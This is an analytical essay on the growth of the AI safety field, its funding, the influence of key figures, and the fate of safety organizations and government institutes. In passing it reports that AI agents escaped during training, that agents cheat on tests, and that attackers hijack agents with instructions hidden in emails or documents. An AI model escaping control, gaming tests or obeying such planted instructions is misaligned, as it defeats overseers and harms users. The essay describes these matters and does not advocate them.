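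This looks like a success for ideas, since researchers took up the subject without joining the field's institutions. But people may have carried some of the influence, because a former fellow who now runs a university group would count as an outsider unless the paper credited the fellowship. Other authors may have had little commitment to safety and followed a fashionable subject. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found that only 22% of authors in its collection of safety and ethics papers had written more than one of them. Paper counts are therefore a poor estimate of how many people have made safety their career.

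### One method that spread and one that faded

Preprints on RLHF rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. According to the compiler, the method succeeded and left the safety field, because companies now use it routinely. That fits the case history, in which Meta and others adopted RLHF without the people who first developed it.

The search terms exaggerate the rise somewhat. They include Direct Preference Optimization, a technique that didn't exist before 2023, so it could raise only the later numbers. Research on language models was also booming. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that articles on large language models grew 886%, or almost tenfold, between 2019 and 2024. RLHF papers grew fortyfold between 2021 and 2024 alone, so the general boom can't account for all of the rise. However, a paper that uses RLHF to make a model better at writing code counts as much as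 one that uses it to make a model more honest.

Agent foundations, by contrast, declined. MIRI pursued this mathematical study of idealized decision-makers in the hope of understanding advanced AI before anyone built it. The dataset has few events for it after 2021, apart from MIRI's move away from technical research in 2024. It is also now a small part of conference research, with 27 of the 2,328 safety papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. But its researchers often published outside such conferences, and keyword searches miss much of the early research because it predates the name.

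The compiler suggests that donors stopped finding abstract theory convincing once researchers could experiment on large models. That is plausible, but the dataset also shows agent foundations receiving more money than one would expect from its number of papers. A small number of papers also doesn't mean the subject's founders had little influence. Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, much of it blog posts and fiction, was among the most common answers in the 2023 survey of influences on careers.

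### Where the money came from

The dataset contains 79 grants and government budgets with a total value of $763.6 million.

| Type of funder | Recorded total | Largest sources |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | $415 million | Open Philanthropy, $177 million; Survival and Flourishing Fund, $144 million |
| Governments | $339 million | Britain's AI Security Institute, $159 million; the British research agency ARIA, $74 million |
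| AI companies' joint safety fund | $9 million | AI Safety Fund, in two rounds |

Almost all the government money dates from 2023 or later. The compiler writes that government funding overtook philanthropy around then, which may be true of the yearly amounts but not of the total. About $255 million of the government money, or three quarters, is announced budgets rather than payments. Canada's CAD$50 million covers five years and Australia's A$29.9 million covers four. Entering such sums all at once makes the recent increase look steeper than the increase in actual spending.

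The philanthropic figures are too low. Open Philanthropy's own annual totals for AI safety add up to about $304 million, but the list of grants includes only $177 million.

Growth rates can also mislead, because they depend on the starting year. The compiler reports that funding for AI governance rose 46-fold, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. But the dataset's history also includes a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy in 2019 to found CSET, the Georgetown think tank. A comparison that started in 2019 and counted that grant in full would show a decline.

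### How much went to field-building

Field-building, also called capacity-building, is the largest category by direction, at $326 million, or 43% of the total. A donor could easily take this as evidence that the field has spent the most on people.

But the field-building category includes the British government's AI taskforce, whose initial £100 million the compiler converts to $125 million. The taskforce became a safety institute, so it counts as an institution under the definitions used here. Without it, field-building would fall to $201 million, or 31% of the remaining money. Some of that $201 million went to organizations that pass grants on to others, so part of it may have paid for research.

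The sorting is also inconsistent. The compiler put the Canadian and Australian safety institutes under evaluations (the testing of models), where they make up more than half of the $96.7 million recorded. Moving similar government bodies between categories can therefore change which direction appears to have received the most money.

### Did interpretability outrun its funding?

The most striking claim in the dataset is that interpretability received about 37 times as much scientific attention, measured in papers, as its funding would predict. The compiler calculated the expected number of papers by multiplying the $1.04 million in grants recorded for interpretability by the average number of papers per dollar across all directions.

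The result depends on the $1.04 million being close to complete. At the same average rate, about $38 million would have removed the gap. The dataset has another $83.6 million, mostly in grants not assigned to any direction, and some of that may have paid for interpretability. It also lists a $50 million investment in the interpretability company Goodfire separately, because investors expect a return. That investment is larger than the missing $38 million, although Goodfire won't spend all of it on research papers.

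Company research is missing entirely from the grant records. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that Anthropic had 40 safety researchers and lists them all under interpretability. Even if only half worked on it, at $200,000 each per year, they would cost $4 million a year, about four times the grants recorded for all years combined. Companies also do a good deal of other safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) attributes 255 papers on safety and reliability between January 2020 and March 2025 to the companies it studied and 438 to the universities, after dividing credit for joint papers.

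Philanthropists may well have made few grants specifically for interpretability, but the 37-fold gap mostly reflects money that the calculation left out.

### Growth, causes and importance

Counts are most useful for showing what grew and in what order, which can rule out some explanations. For example, government grants can't have started the growth in safety research, because the number of papers was already increasing before much of that money existed. But the steepest growth followed the release of ChatGPT, the first government safety institutes and a large increase in grants, which all came within about a year of each other, so the order of events doesn't show how much each contributed.

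*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, found that publications had been increasing since 2016 and assumed that the spread of deep learning was part of the reason. Measuring safety papers as a share of all accepted papers adjusts for the growth of AI research. A stricter test would compare them only with papers on language models, which many safety researchers study. This would probably show a smaller rise, because papers on language models have been increasing much faster than those on most other subjects.

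Acknowledgments give more direct evidence about funders. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found Open Philanthropy credited in 120 safety papers, about 5% of those it could examine. The next most credited philanthropic funder appeared in 10 papers. The researchers who credited Open Philanthropy presumably received its money, but many might have found another grant or written a similar paper without one.

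Citations are the usual way to measure how much a paper mattered. ETO found that safety articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. In its newer data, safety articles with an author at Microsoft averaged about 100, and those with an author at the Technical University of Munich about 28. The difference could come from better research or a better-known employer. Citations also mainly measure influence on other researchers. Some documents that influenced companies and governments, such as the ARC Evals outline for safety frameworks, were web pages rather than academic papers.

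A research topic's influence can differ greatly from its share of papers. Company safety frameworks and government institutes both depend on tests for dangerous capabilities, but only 55 of the 2,328 conference papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* are about such tests. Interpretability has had much less effect on safety rules but accounts for 657 of the papers.

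## Whether a few individuals account for most of the influence

A count of papers gives a minor experiment the same weight as the article that started a line of research. Many people in AI safety think that influence is much more uneven than output, and that a handful of individuals account for most of the influence. If they are right, those few people have been the main channel.

### What the claim means

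Nobody disputes that a few authors attract most of the citations and attention. The stronger claim is that if the top few people had never taken up the subject, most of the changes the field brought about would have come much later or not at all.

A fair test of this claim has to remove the whole group at once. Adding up each person's removal credit isn't enough, because two researchers who could each have done the other's work get little credit separately, though losing both would be serious. Suppose the field has had 100 units of impact. Without the top ten people, everyone else would have produced 30, and the ten would have produced 20 by themselves. The ten then account for 70 of the 100, but by the same reasoning the others account for 80. A few people can therefore account for most of the influence even when everyone else is needed too, because founders need staff and writers need readers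 who act.

### Ngo's four waves

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to think the people who worried about AI early were mostly lucky to be right. He now thinks they were exceptionally good, and he sorts the field's central people into four waves.

| Wave | When they became involved | Some of Ngo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Before about 2015; they set up the first institutions and ideas | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, Holden Karnofsky, Shane Legg |
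| Old guard | Before about 2015; they joined or supported the founders | Paul Christiano, Chris Olah, Oliver Habryka |
| Safety scalers | About 2015 to 2020 | Beth Barnes, Rohin Shah, Dan Hendrycks, Ngo himself |
| Newcomers | Roughly the five years after that | Marius Hobbhahn, Leo Gao |

Ngo keeps finding that his most insightful conversations are with people who were in the field from the start, and he wonders whether anyone who joined later could have founded it. He admits that the lists are based on intuition and gossip.

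Good conversation is weak evidence of impact, and Ngo's idea of good thinking about AI probably comes largely from the people he is judging. He also suggests that timing may matter as much as ability, because early blogs brought people and ideas together in a way that is hard to repeat, and because the founders of any school of thought seem brilliant partly because they handle its ideas better than anyone else. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that about a dozen people who attended the same college between 2017 and 2020 now work full-time on AI safety, far more than from the university's other colleges. Some of them probably persuaded the others, so joining the field before ChatGPT is not in itself a sign of unusual insight.

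### Readers with money and companies

Yudkowsky reached most of his readers online. According to Timelines Wiki, the forum LessWrong grew out of his posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Robin Hanson started in 2006. Bostrom wrote for academics and then for a wider public. In a 2003 paper he introduced the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that makes paperclips at the expense of everything people value.

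A few such readers with money or companies probably mattered more than all the rest, though surveys of people in the field count each reader equally. Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype, became a major donor after reading Yudkowsky's essays, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of his money, accounts for about a third of the philanthropic grants in the July 2026 dataset.

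Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis and Legg met the investor Peter Thiel, who became an early backer, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organized. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, saying he had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky did not want to speed it up, and Altman may have been teasing a prominent critic in a brief post.

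Bostrom is linked to OpenAI mainly through Elon Musk. In August 2014 Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The following May, in an email that became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman told him that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop the development of AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. They announced OpenAI that December.

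The email shows two motives, worry about AI and worry about Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. Musk had also spoken of dangerous outcomes from AI in a television interview in June 2014, shortly before *Superintelligence* came out. Without the book, he and Altman might well have founded a similar company. If Yudkowsky, his institute and its conferences had also been absent, there would have been fewer connections among founders, funders and arguments. DeepMind might then have found money later or elsewhere, and without DeepMind, Altman and Musk would have had less reason to worry about Google.

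### Christiano's several roles

Christiano's influence is easier to trace because he worked directly on the outcomes. He helped develop RLHF, founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021 and supplied much of the original content of company safety frameworks. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's new safety institute.

Most of Christiano's contributions could plausibly have come from someone else, but from a different person in each case. John Schulman might have developed RLHF, a government adviser might have proposed the safety levels, and another researcher could have taken the official post. Replacing Christiano might therefore have taken three or four people.

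His early success may also have led to some of his later opportunities. A researcher with a well-known method finds it easier to raise money for an institute, and an institute gives its founder access to companies and officials. So a long list of roles can reflect reputation as well as ability.

### Discoveries that several people make

Historians have recorded thousands of cases in which scientists made similar discoveries independently. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton wrote that such cases suggest discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 cases in 1922. Merton pointed out that this idea is itself an example of the pattern, because writers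 from Macaulay and Engels to Einstein had repeatedly arrived at it.

*Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post about Merton's work, quotes his bolder hypothesis from 1961 that all discoveries are in principle multiples, even those that only one person seems to have made. One of Merton's examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other people made them again.

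Merton still thought great scientists mattered. He described a scientific genius as equivalent to "a considerable array of other scientists" of varying talent. This fits Christiano's record fairly well, since others could probably have made each contribution, but perhaps no other single person would have made them all.

A list of multiple discoveries doesn't show how common they are. Once someone publishes a result, other people have less reason to find it for themselves, so we rarely learn whether they would have. Some rediscoveries also come decades later, and a delay that long would matter a great deal in AI safety.

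Merton's condition about attention also matters, because by 2000 several people had warned about intelligent machines but very few were working on the problem. The science fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge had popularized the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 1993 essay that was easy to find. Seven years passed before anyone founded an organization to work on the subject, and it began by trying to build a superintelligent AI. One early participant recalls becoming worried about an AI takeover after reading a Vinge novel in 1994, but he went into cryptography because he assumed that plenty of smarter people would work on AI safety.

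Ngo doesn't consider seven years a long gap. But people who could have acted left the job to others who never took it up, which suggests the founders were harder to replace than the people who gave the general warning. Many more researchers now pay attention to AI safety, so Merton's argument applies more strongly to methods published today.

### The same citations with different impact

Citation counts can show how concentrated citations are, but they can't settle how replaceable the leading researchers were. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, the most cited has 10,000 citations, the second has half as many, the third a third as many, and so on down to the last, who has 10. The top ten researchers, or 1% of the field, have 29,290 of the roughly 74,900 citations, about 39%.

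Suppose that citations perfectly measure the value of the work, that each result's value is spread evenly over ten years, and that without its author someone else would have produced it later. The field would then lose a tenth of a result's value if it came a year later. The table shows the total loss, in citations, under three assumptions about the delay.

| Delay without the original author | Loss from the top ten's work | Loss from everyone else's work | Top ten's share of the loss |
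|---|---|---|---|
| Six months for the top ten, two years for the others | 1,465 | 9,113 | 14% |
| One year for everyone | 2,929 | 4,557 | 39% |
| Eight years for the top ten, six months for the others | 23,432 | 2,278 | 91% |

The same citations are compatible with all three results. In the first row, the stars are easier to replace than ordinary researchers. This could happen because important problems attract competitors, so several groups may be close to the same answer when one of them publishes, while an obscure problem may have only one person working on it. The last row would fit a field whose leaders saw problems that almost nobody else had noticed, which is roughly what Ngo believes about the founders.

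### How early luck grows

Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested how much being popular makes a song more popular. Their 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the rest into eight separate "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero.

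In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than among people who chose independently. They were also harder to predict, because a song could do well in one world and poorly in another. Both effects grew in a second experiment, in which the researchers listed the songs by popularity. The best songs, judged by the independent listeners' choices, still rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

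*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, reversed the songs' popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

AI safety writing spreads in a similar way. LessWrong displays readers' votes, and people often choose what to read from other people's recommendations. We can't observe what would have happened if another early writer had attracted the first few hundred readers, but that writer might now be the famous one, provided their work was good enough.

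Researchers tend to credit the best-known person involved, a tendency Robert Merton called the Matthew effect. Histories of RLHF, for example, usually start with the 2017 paper "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" and not with the earlier work it built on. Estimates of individual impact based on such histories would overstate how much depended on the most famous people.

However, someone who became influential through luck may still be hard to replace. A song stays the same when it becomes popular, but a researcher who gets early attention gets better colleagues, more money and more practice. After ten years, that researcher may be able to do things that an equally talented but less lucky one cannot. Ngo's question of whether the early people were good or lucky is therefore separate from the question of what would happen without them now.

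### What happens when leading scientists die

Sudden deaths let economists study the loss of a leading scientist when nobody could have planned for it. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, examined 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. They followed 5,267 of these scientists' coauthors at American medical schools and matched nearly all of them with similar coauthors of eminent scientists who had survived.

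After the star died, the coauthors' output fell by about 8%, with papers in often-cited journals weighted more heavily. Excluding papers written with the star, it fell by about 5%. The drop developed over several years, and output didn't recover.

The effect appeared even though most coauthors had only loose ties to the star. The average coauthor had written fewer than three papers with the star, the last about nine years before the star's death. The average star had 47 coauthors, so a 5% loss in each one's output adds up to the output of about two and a half typical coauthors.

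Coauthors who worked on topics closest to the star's lost more, as did coauthors of the most cited stars. Those whose star had good connections to the funding system lost no more than others. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas more than a patron, but couldn't rule out some kinds of patronage, such as influence over journal editors.

When a scientist's colleagues publish less after the scientist dies, the subject as a whole may not decline. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, therefore looked at whole subfields. They compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which 452 eminent scientists had been active before dying with 31,142 subfields whose eminent scientists had survived. Output was declining in both groups by the time of the death, so they measured the effect as the difference between the groups.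 Relative to the comparison subfields, papers by the dead scientists' collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Because the collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, the total was about 5% higher than in the comparison subfields, a difference too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Most of the relative growth came from newcomers to the subfield. They worked on its central questions but drew on more recent research and mostly didn't build on the star's work. Their additional papers were especially likely to become highly cited. They didn't publish more overall, so they seem to have shifted effort from other subjects.

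Few of the stars could have kept outsiders away directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 had sat on panels that judged grant applications, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Fewer outsiders also seemed to enter a field when the star's former collaborators held influential positions, but the evidence for this was weaker.

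A leading scientist can be much harder for colleagues to replace than for the field as a whole. Subfields that lost one produced about as many papers as similar subfields that didn't, but the research took different directions. If these scientists made a lasting difference, much of it was in which ideas people pursued.

### From medicine to a small, young field

American medical schools had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, so when a subfield lost its star, many researchers nearby could have moved into it. AI safety had almost no such researchers nearby in 2000. If Yudkowsky and Bostrom had dropped the subject then, nobody could have counted on a neighboring group to take it up. The situation is different now, since most of the growth in safety papers has come from authors with no recorded link to AI safety organizations.

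The biomedical stars also died after establishing themselves, at an average age of 57 in the earlier study. Studying their deaths can reveal what a field loses when a successful career ends early, but not what would have happened if the person had never entered it. The claim about AI safety's founders mainly concerns their early work. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that a dominant figure may even be good for a new field, because shared assumptions and methods let people build on each other's results.

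They also expect insiders to have an advantage where research needs expensive, specialized equipment. Much AI safety research needs access to the most advanced models, which only a few companies can provide, so an outsider with a better idea might be unable to test it. Neither study measured effects on companies or laws, the outcomes that matter most here.

The 2019 results may still help answer Ngo's question of why nobody has created a new approach to AI safety in the past decade. Prominent founders may discourage people who would otherwise try. Nobody has tested whether this happens in AI safety, and others would answer that the existing approaches are good enough or that the problem is very hard.

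The claim that a few individuals account for most of the influence is most plausible for the years before about 2015, when few people could have replaced the founders and a handful of readers started or funded the companies. It is much less plausible for research since then.

### Finding such people in advance

Because of this view, Ngo no longer wants to recruit large numbers of people and hope that something good results. He aims his outreach at the very best people, which requires someone to recognize them before they have done their best work.

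Suppose ten people in a group of 1,000 will turn out to be exceptional. A selection test identifies nine of them, but also selects 99 of the other 990. A donor who supports ten of these 108 people at random will find fewer than one exceptional person on average, while a donor who supports all 108 will find nine. This hypothetical test is probably better than any the field has. In the MATS fellowship, applications explained at most about a third of the variation in mentors' later ratings. If impact is very uneven, missing an exceptional person means losing a lot of impact, which is a reason to try out more people when the test is poor.

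In the 1990s, credentials would have been a bad way to choose a leader. A donor might have picked Vinge, a professor who had written the best-known essay on the subject, but as far as early participants know, he never joined their discussions. Yudkowsky was a teenager without a degree who at first wanted superhuman AI to arrive as soon as possible.

Working with people reveals more about them than their credentials do, but it takes time and still depends on the observer's standards. Someone who hosted eight retreats for about 60 people in 2022 and 2023 judged that only two participants had a good grasp of the core ideas about alignment. The host still favored spreading those ideas widely, because selecting people takes a lot of resources and is unreliable, and even very capable people may never come across a good explanation. Ngo also suspects that people who need social proof, meaning they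 need to see respected people take a subject seriously, are seldom the ones who think most clearly about it, though he says he needed a lot of social proof himself before he joined the field.

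## What happened when safety organizations closed, changed purpose or lost independence

Economists learned what leading scientists contributed by studying what happened after those scientists died. An organization's closure allows a similar test. If the staff carry on the same work elsewhere, people or ideas were sustaining it, but if the work stops, the organization was probably necessary.

What happens after an organization closes is only partial evidence of how much it mattered. Organizations seldom close without warning, so staff may have been leaving for years before the closure. A subject can also survive because another institution takes it over, which shows that the old institution was replaceable but not that researchers can do without an institution. And an organization that researchers no longer need may still have been essential for bringing them together.

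Four prominent cases since 2022 had quite different causes. In one, MIRI was repurposed. An organization is repurposed when its mission changes but its staff, budget or legal form continues.

| Organization | Cause | Staff | Research agenda | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, closed April 2024 | Conflict with its faculty at Oxford | Scattered among companies, nonprofits, universities and government | AI governance moved to GovAI in 2021; broader questions split up | A university home for long, speculative projects |
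| OpenAI's Superalignment team, dissolved May 2024 | Both leaders resigned | Some went to Anthropic, others to different teams at OpenAI | Continued at both companies | Its claim on computing power |
| MIRI, changed purpose in 2024 | Its leaders decided research would be too slow | Founders stayed, mathematicians left | Continued on a small scale elsewhere | The main employer in agent foundations |
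| FTX Future Fund, collapsed November 2022 | Fraud and bankruptcy at FTX | Resigned, then found other jobs in the field | None of its own; it funded other people's | A large donor, and grants it had promised |

### The Future of Humanity Institute

According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from raising money or hiring in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute didn't close for lack of donors; Open Philanthropy had awarded it more than £13 million in 2018.

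The institute blamed "administrative headwinds" in its closing statement. Anders Sandberg, who had worked there for most of its existence, wrote in its final report that a fast-moving institute fitted badly with the rigid rules around it. The university gave less detail, saying that it regularly reviews how to organize research and that researchers elsewhere at Oxford would probably continue the work.

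The hiring freeze began in 2020, so two later scandals can't explain it, though they may have hardened the faculty's attitude. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism, collapsed in November 2022. Two months later Nick Bostrom, the institute's director, apologized for a racist email he had written in 1996.

Because of the freeze, the institute also lost many of its people long before it closed. Its AI governance program left Oxford in 2021 and became GovAI, an independent nonprofit. Allan Dafoe, who had led the program, went to DeepMind, and Jade Leung went to OpenAI. After the closure, Sandberg moved to a research institute in Stockholm, and Bostrom set up a small nonprofit.

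AI governance research was therefore able to continue without Oxford, though many of the researchers might never have worked together without the institute. Work on the institute's broader subjects, such as the moral status of digital minds, is harder to trace because the people who studied them no longer share an employer. A comparison of the years just before and after April 2024 would probably show little change. The larger loss may be the people the institute couldn't hire after 2020, though nobody knows whom it would have hired.

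### OpenAI's Superalignment team and its successors

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, a fixed amount that would become a smaller share of the total as the company acquired more. If OpenAI's computing power hypothetically tripled every year, the team's share would fall to less than 7% after one year and about 2% after two. Former employees told reporters that the team never got close to the promised amount and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests.

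Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning and said he would continue the same research there, including scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check. Ilya Sutskever, the other leader, founded a company, Safe Superintelligence.

Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic is weak evidence that the research depended on him, because the idea was established at both companies. Anthropic already had a group working on scalable oversight, and OpenAI kept publishing alignment research after he left.

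OpenAI ended an arrangement that gave one team its own claim on the company's computing power. If the former employees are right, the company had barely honored that claim, so closing the team probably reduced research by less than the 20% figure suggests.

OpenAI continued to reorganize its safety staff. In October 2024 it disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how well prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. Miles Brundage, who had led the team, left and later founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. A Mission Alignment team, created in September 2024, lasted until February 2026.

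The procedures under OpenAI's safety framework survived several changes of leadership in the same period. They were part of the process for releasing a model, while the teams that OpenAI dissolved mostly did research or gave advice. That may have made the teams easier to close, although a few cases at one company aren't enough to establish a general rule.

### MIRI's turn to public argument

MIRI kept its name and its best-known people but gave up most of its original research. It had concentrated on mathematics since 2013. In 2020 it reported that the main research effort it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would now put policy and public communication first. Its leaders thought that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that the best remaining hope was an international agreement to stop building more powerful AI.

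The agent foundations team left MIRI that year. Individuals and a few small groups still study the subject, such as Alex Altair's Dovetail and researchers around the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy. The research may have declined because it depended on MIRI as an employer, or because it wasn't producing enough to attract anyone else. MIRI's own leaders had lost much of their confidence in it, but we can't tell from this case which explanation is right.

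Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president at the time, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it became a *New York Times* bestseller. Much of the argument goes back to essays Yudkowsky wrote in the 2000s. MIRI paid salaries and helped with publicity, but a new nonprofit with the same budget and unknown authors would have struggled to get the same attention. The book's campaign therefore depends more on Yudkowsky and Soares than MIRI's proposals for an international treaty do, since other staff could continue the treaty work.

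### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund was a foundation financed by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, and some of his colleagues. It began making grants in February 2022, and its whole staff resigned that November. By then it had awarded at least $18.7 million to identifiable AI safety projects, and perhaps $32 million to AI safety in all. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

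This is the clearest test of the four because the fund collapsed for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work it paid for. Its staff were soon working elsewhere. Leopold Aschenbrenner joined the Superalignment team, and Avital Balwit went to Anthropic. Nick Beckstead, who had run the fund, later led the Secure AI Project, one of the sponsors of California's SB 53.

Some grantees also recovered. Redwood Research received $6.6 million from FTX in July 2022. Open Philanthropy gave it $10.7 million in 2022 and $5.3 million in 2023. In 2026, Redwood helped investigate OpenAI's monitoring. Open Philanthropy also invited applications from people who had lost their grants.

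That recovery depended on another rich donor being willing to replace the money. FTX's bankruptcy managers also wanted money back. Effective Ventures, the charity that then included 80,000 Hours, agreed to return about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

This account leaves out small projects, because someone who gave up a research plan when a promised grant never arrived probably left no public record. A good follow-up would compare people whose grants arrived before November with those whose approved grants hadn't yet arrived, since the difference between them would often be luck. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

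Any count of closures has the same gap, because new groups announce themselves but small ones often stop without telling anyone. The dataset of the field's history released in July 2026 records 31 new organizations between 2024 and mid-2026 but only eight closures or changes of purpose.

### New names for two government institutes

Government bodies are harder to close quietly, but officials can change their purpose without closing them. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

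The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. In announcing the change, the Commerce Department was more hostile to what had come before, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* reproduces the announcement.

CAISI changed its name again in the autumn of 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because of an executive order of 29 September. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the order made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI.

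Other names changed too. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The international network that American officials first convened in 2024 as a group of "AI Safety Institutes" is now named for "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science". Britain coordinates the network, as its science and technology department (DSIT) announced in December 2025. But Australia and Germany still chose names that include "safety" for their new government institutes.

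### Whether the work changed

Adding "security" to its name seems to have changed little of the British institute's research on catastrophic risks. AISI, as the institute calls itself, described its approach to misuse and loss of control less than a month after the change. In May 2025 it published a research agenda, and that summer it worked with other funders to start the Alignment Project, a £15 million program of grants for alignment research.

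Much of the American work also continued. The old institute had set up a taskforce on national security testing with experts from six parts of the government. By May 2026, the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* from NIST, the standards agency that houses the center. The center also kept researching agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to make an AI agent do something harmful. It had written about such attacks in January 2025 and was testing models against them in July 2026.

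CAISI kept testing American models after its 2025 renaming but published far less about them. In late 2024, the American and British institutes published results from joint pre-release tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. NIST's list of the center's work through May 2026 shows no comparable report on an American model after the renaming. The models it covers are from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

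The center's current mandate helps explain this shift. Its duties, as listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include evaluating "adversary" systems and opposing burdensome foreign regulation. The document directs the center to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and doesn't mention AI escaping human control.

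Staff have still worked on safety. The center's research blog discusses agents that cheat on tests. NIST also lists a CAISSI document on preparing for incidents while companies train and test AI, which is when OpenAI's agents escaped that summer. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, calls the 2025 renaming "more than cosmetic". That seems right for the center's public role, but the new name reflects its research less well.

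### The halt on publication

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the order on voluntary testing that followed the alarm over Mythos. A week later, news broke that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a republished *Wall Street Journal* article, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The officials also told the center to take down its announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, but its internal tests continued.

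The order gave part of the center's subject area to other agencies. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency would develop classified tests of what advanced models can do in cyberattacks, and the head of the NSA would decide when to share results with developers and researchers. Some officials thought the order had assigned other agencies work that CAISI was already doing.

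A detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help criminals, which is a reasonable argument for secrecy. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, accepted that the NSA had an important role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that CAISI's reports helped outside researchers and that its warnings about DeepSeek helped companies avoid unsafe models. CAISI can provide both benefits without publishing instructions for an attack.

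The halt was partial. On 17 July CAISI released a report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, nine days after finishing the report. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the model as probably the most capable one whose weights anyone could download, but well behind the strongest American models at hacking. On a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview.

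CAISI also had access to versions of American models that the public can't use. For the comparison, it tested Mythos Preview and two other American models with some of their outer safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. The report gave readers some information about these models, but only to compare them with a Chinese one.

Chris Fall, CAISI's director, resigned three days after the report came out. A Commerce Department official cited in Axios' *Scoop* said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. The department made Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, acting director and expected to announce a permanent one within weeks. No public evidence shows that Fall left because of the halt.

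*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, reported in November that the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The GLM-5.2 report was an exception, and the undated document on incidents may be another. But members of Congress had been asking since August why the safety reports had stopped, and in late November the July assessment was still the latest model report on the center's main page.

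The center's case is a better test of an institution's influence than most closures, because the center kept its tests, trained staff and access to models, and continued to use them. Officials changed what it could publish, and the public lost access to most of its findings. The ideas and people were enough to produce the assessments, but people outside the government could use them only if the institution was allowed to publish them.

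### Independence, money and access

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think closer contact with the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money.

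Both could happen at once. Access to the president helps a testing body that finds something alarming, as the Mythos episode showed, but it also gives his staff an early chance to suppress the finding. An informal arrangement makes suppression harder to detect because it leaves fewer records.

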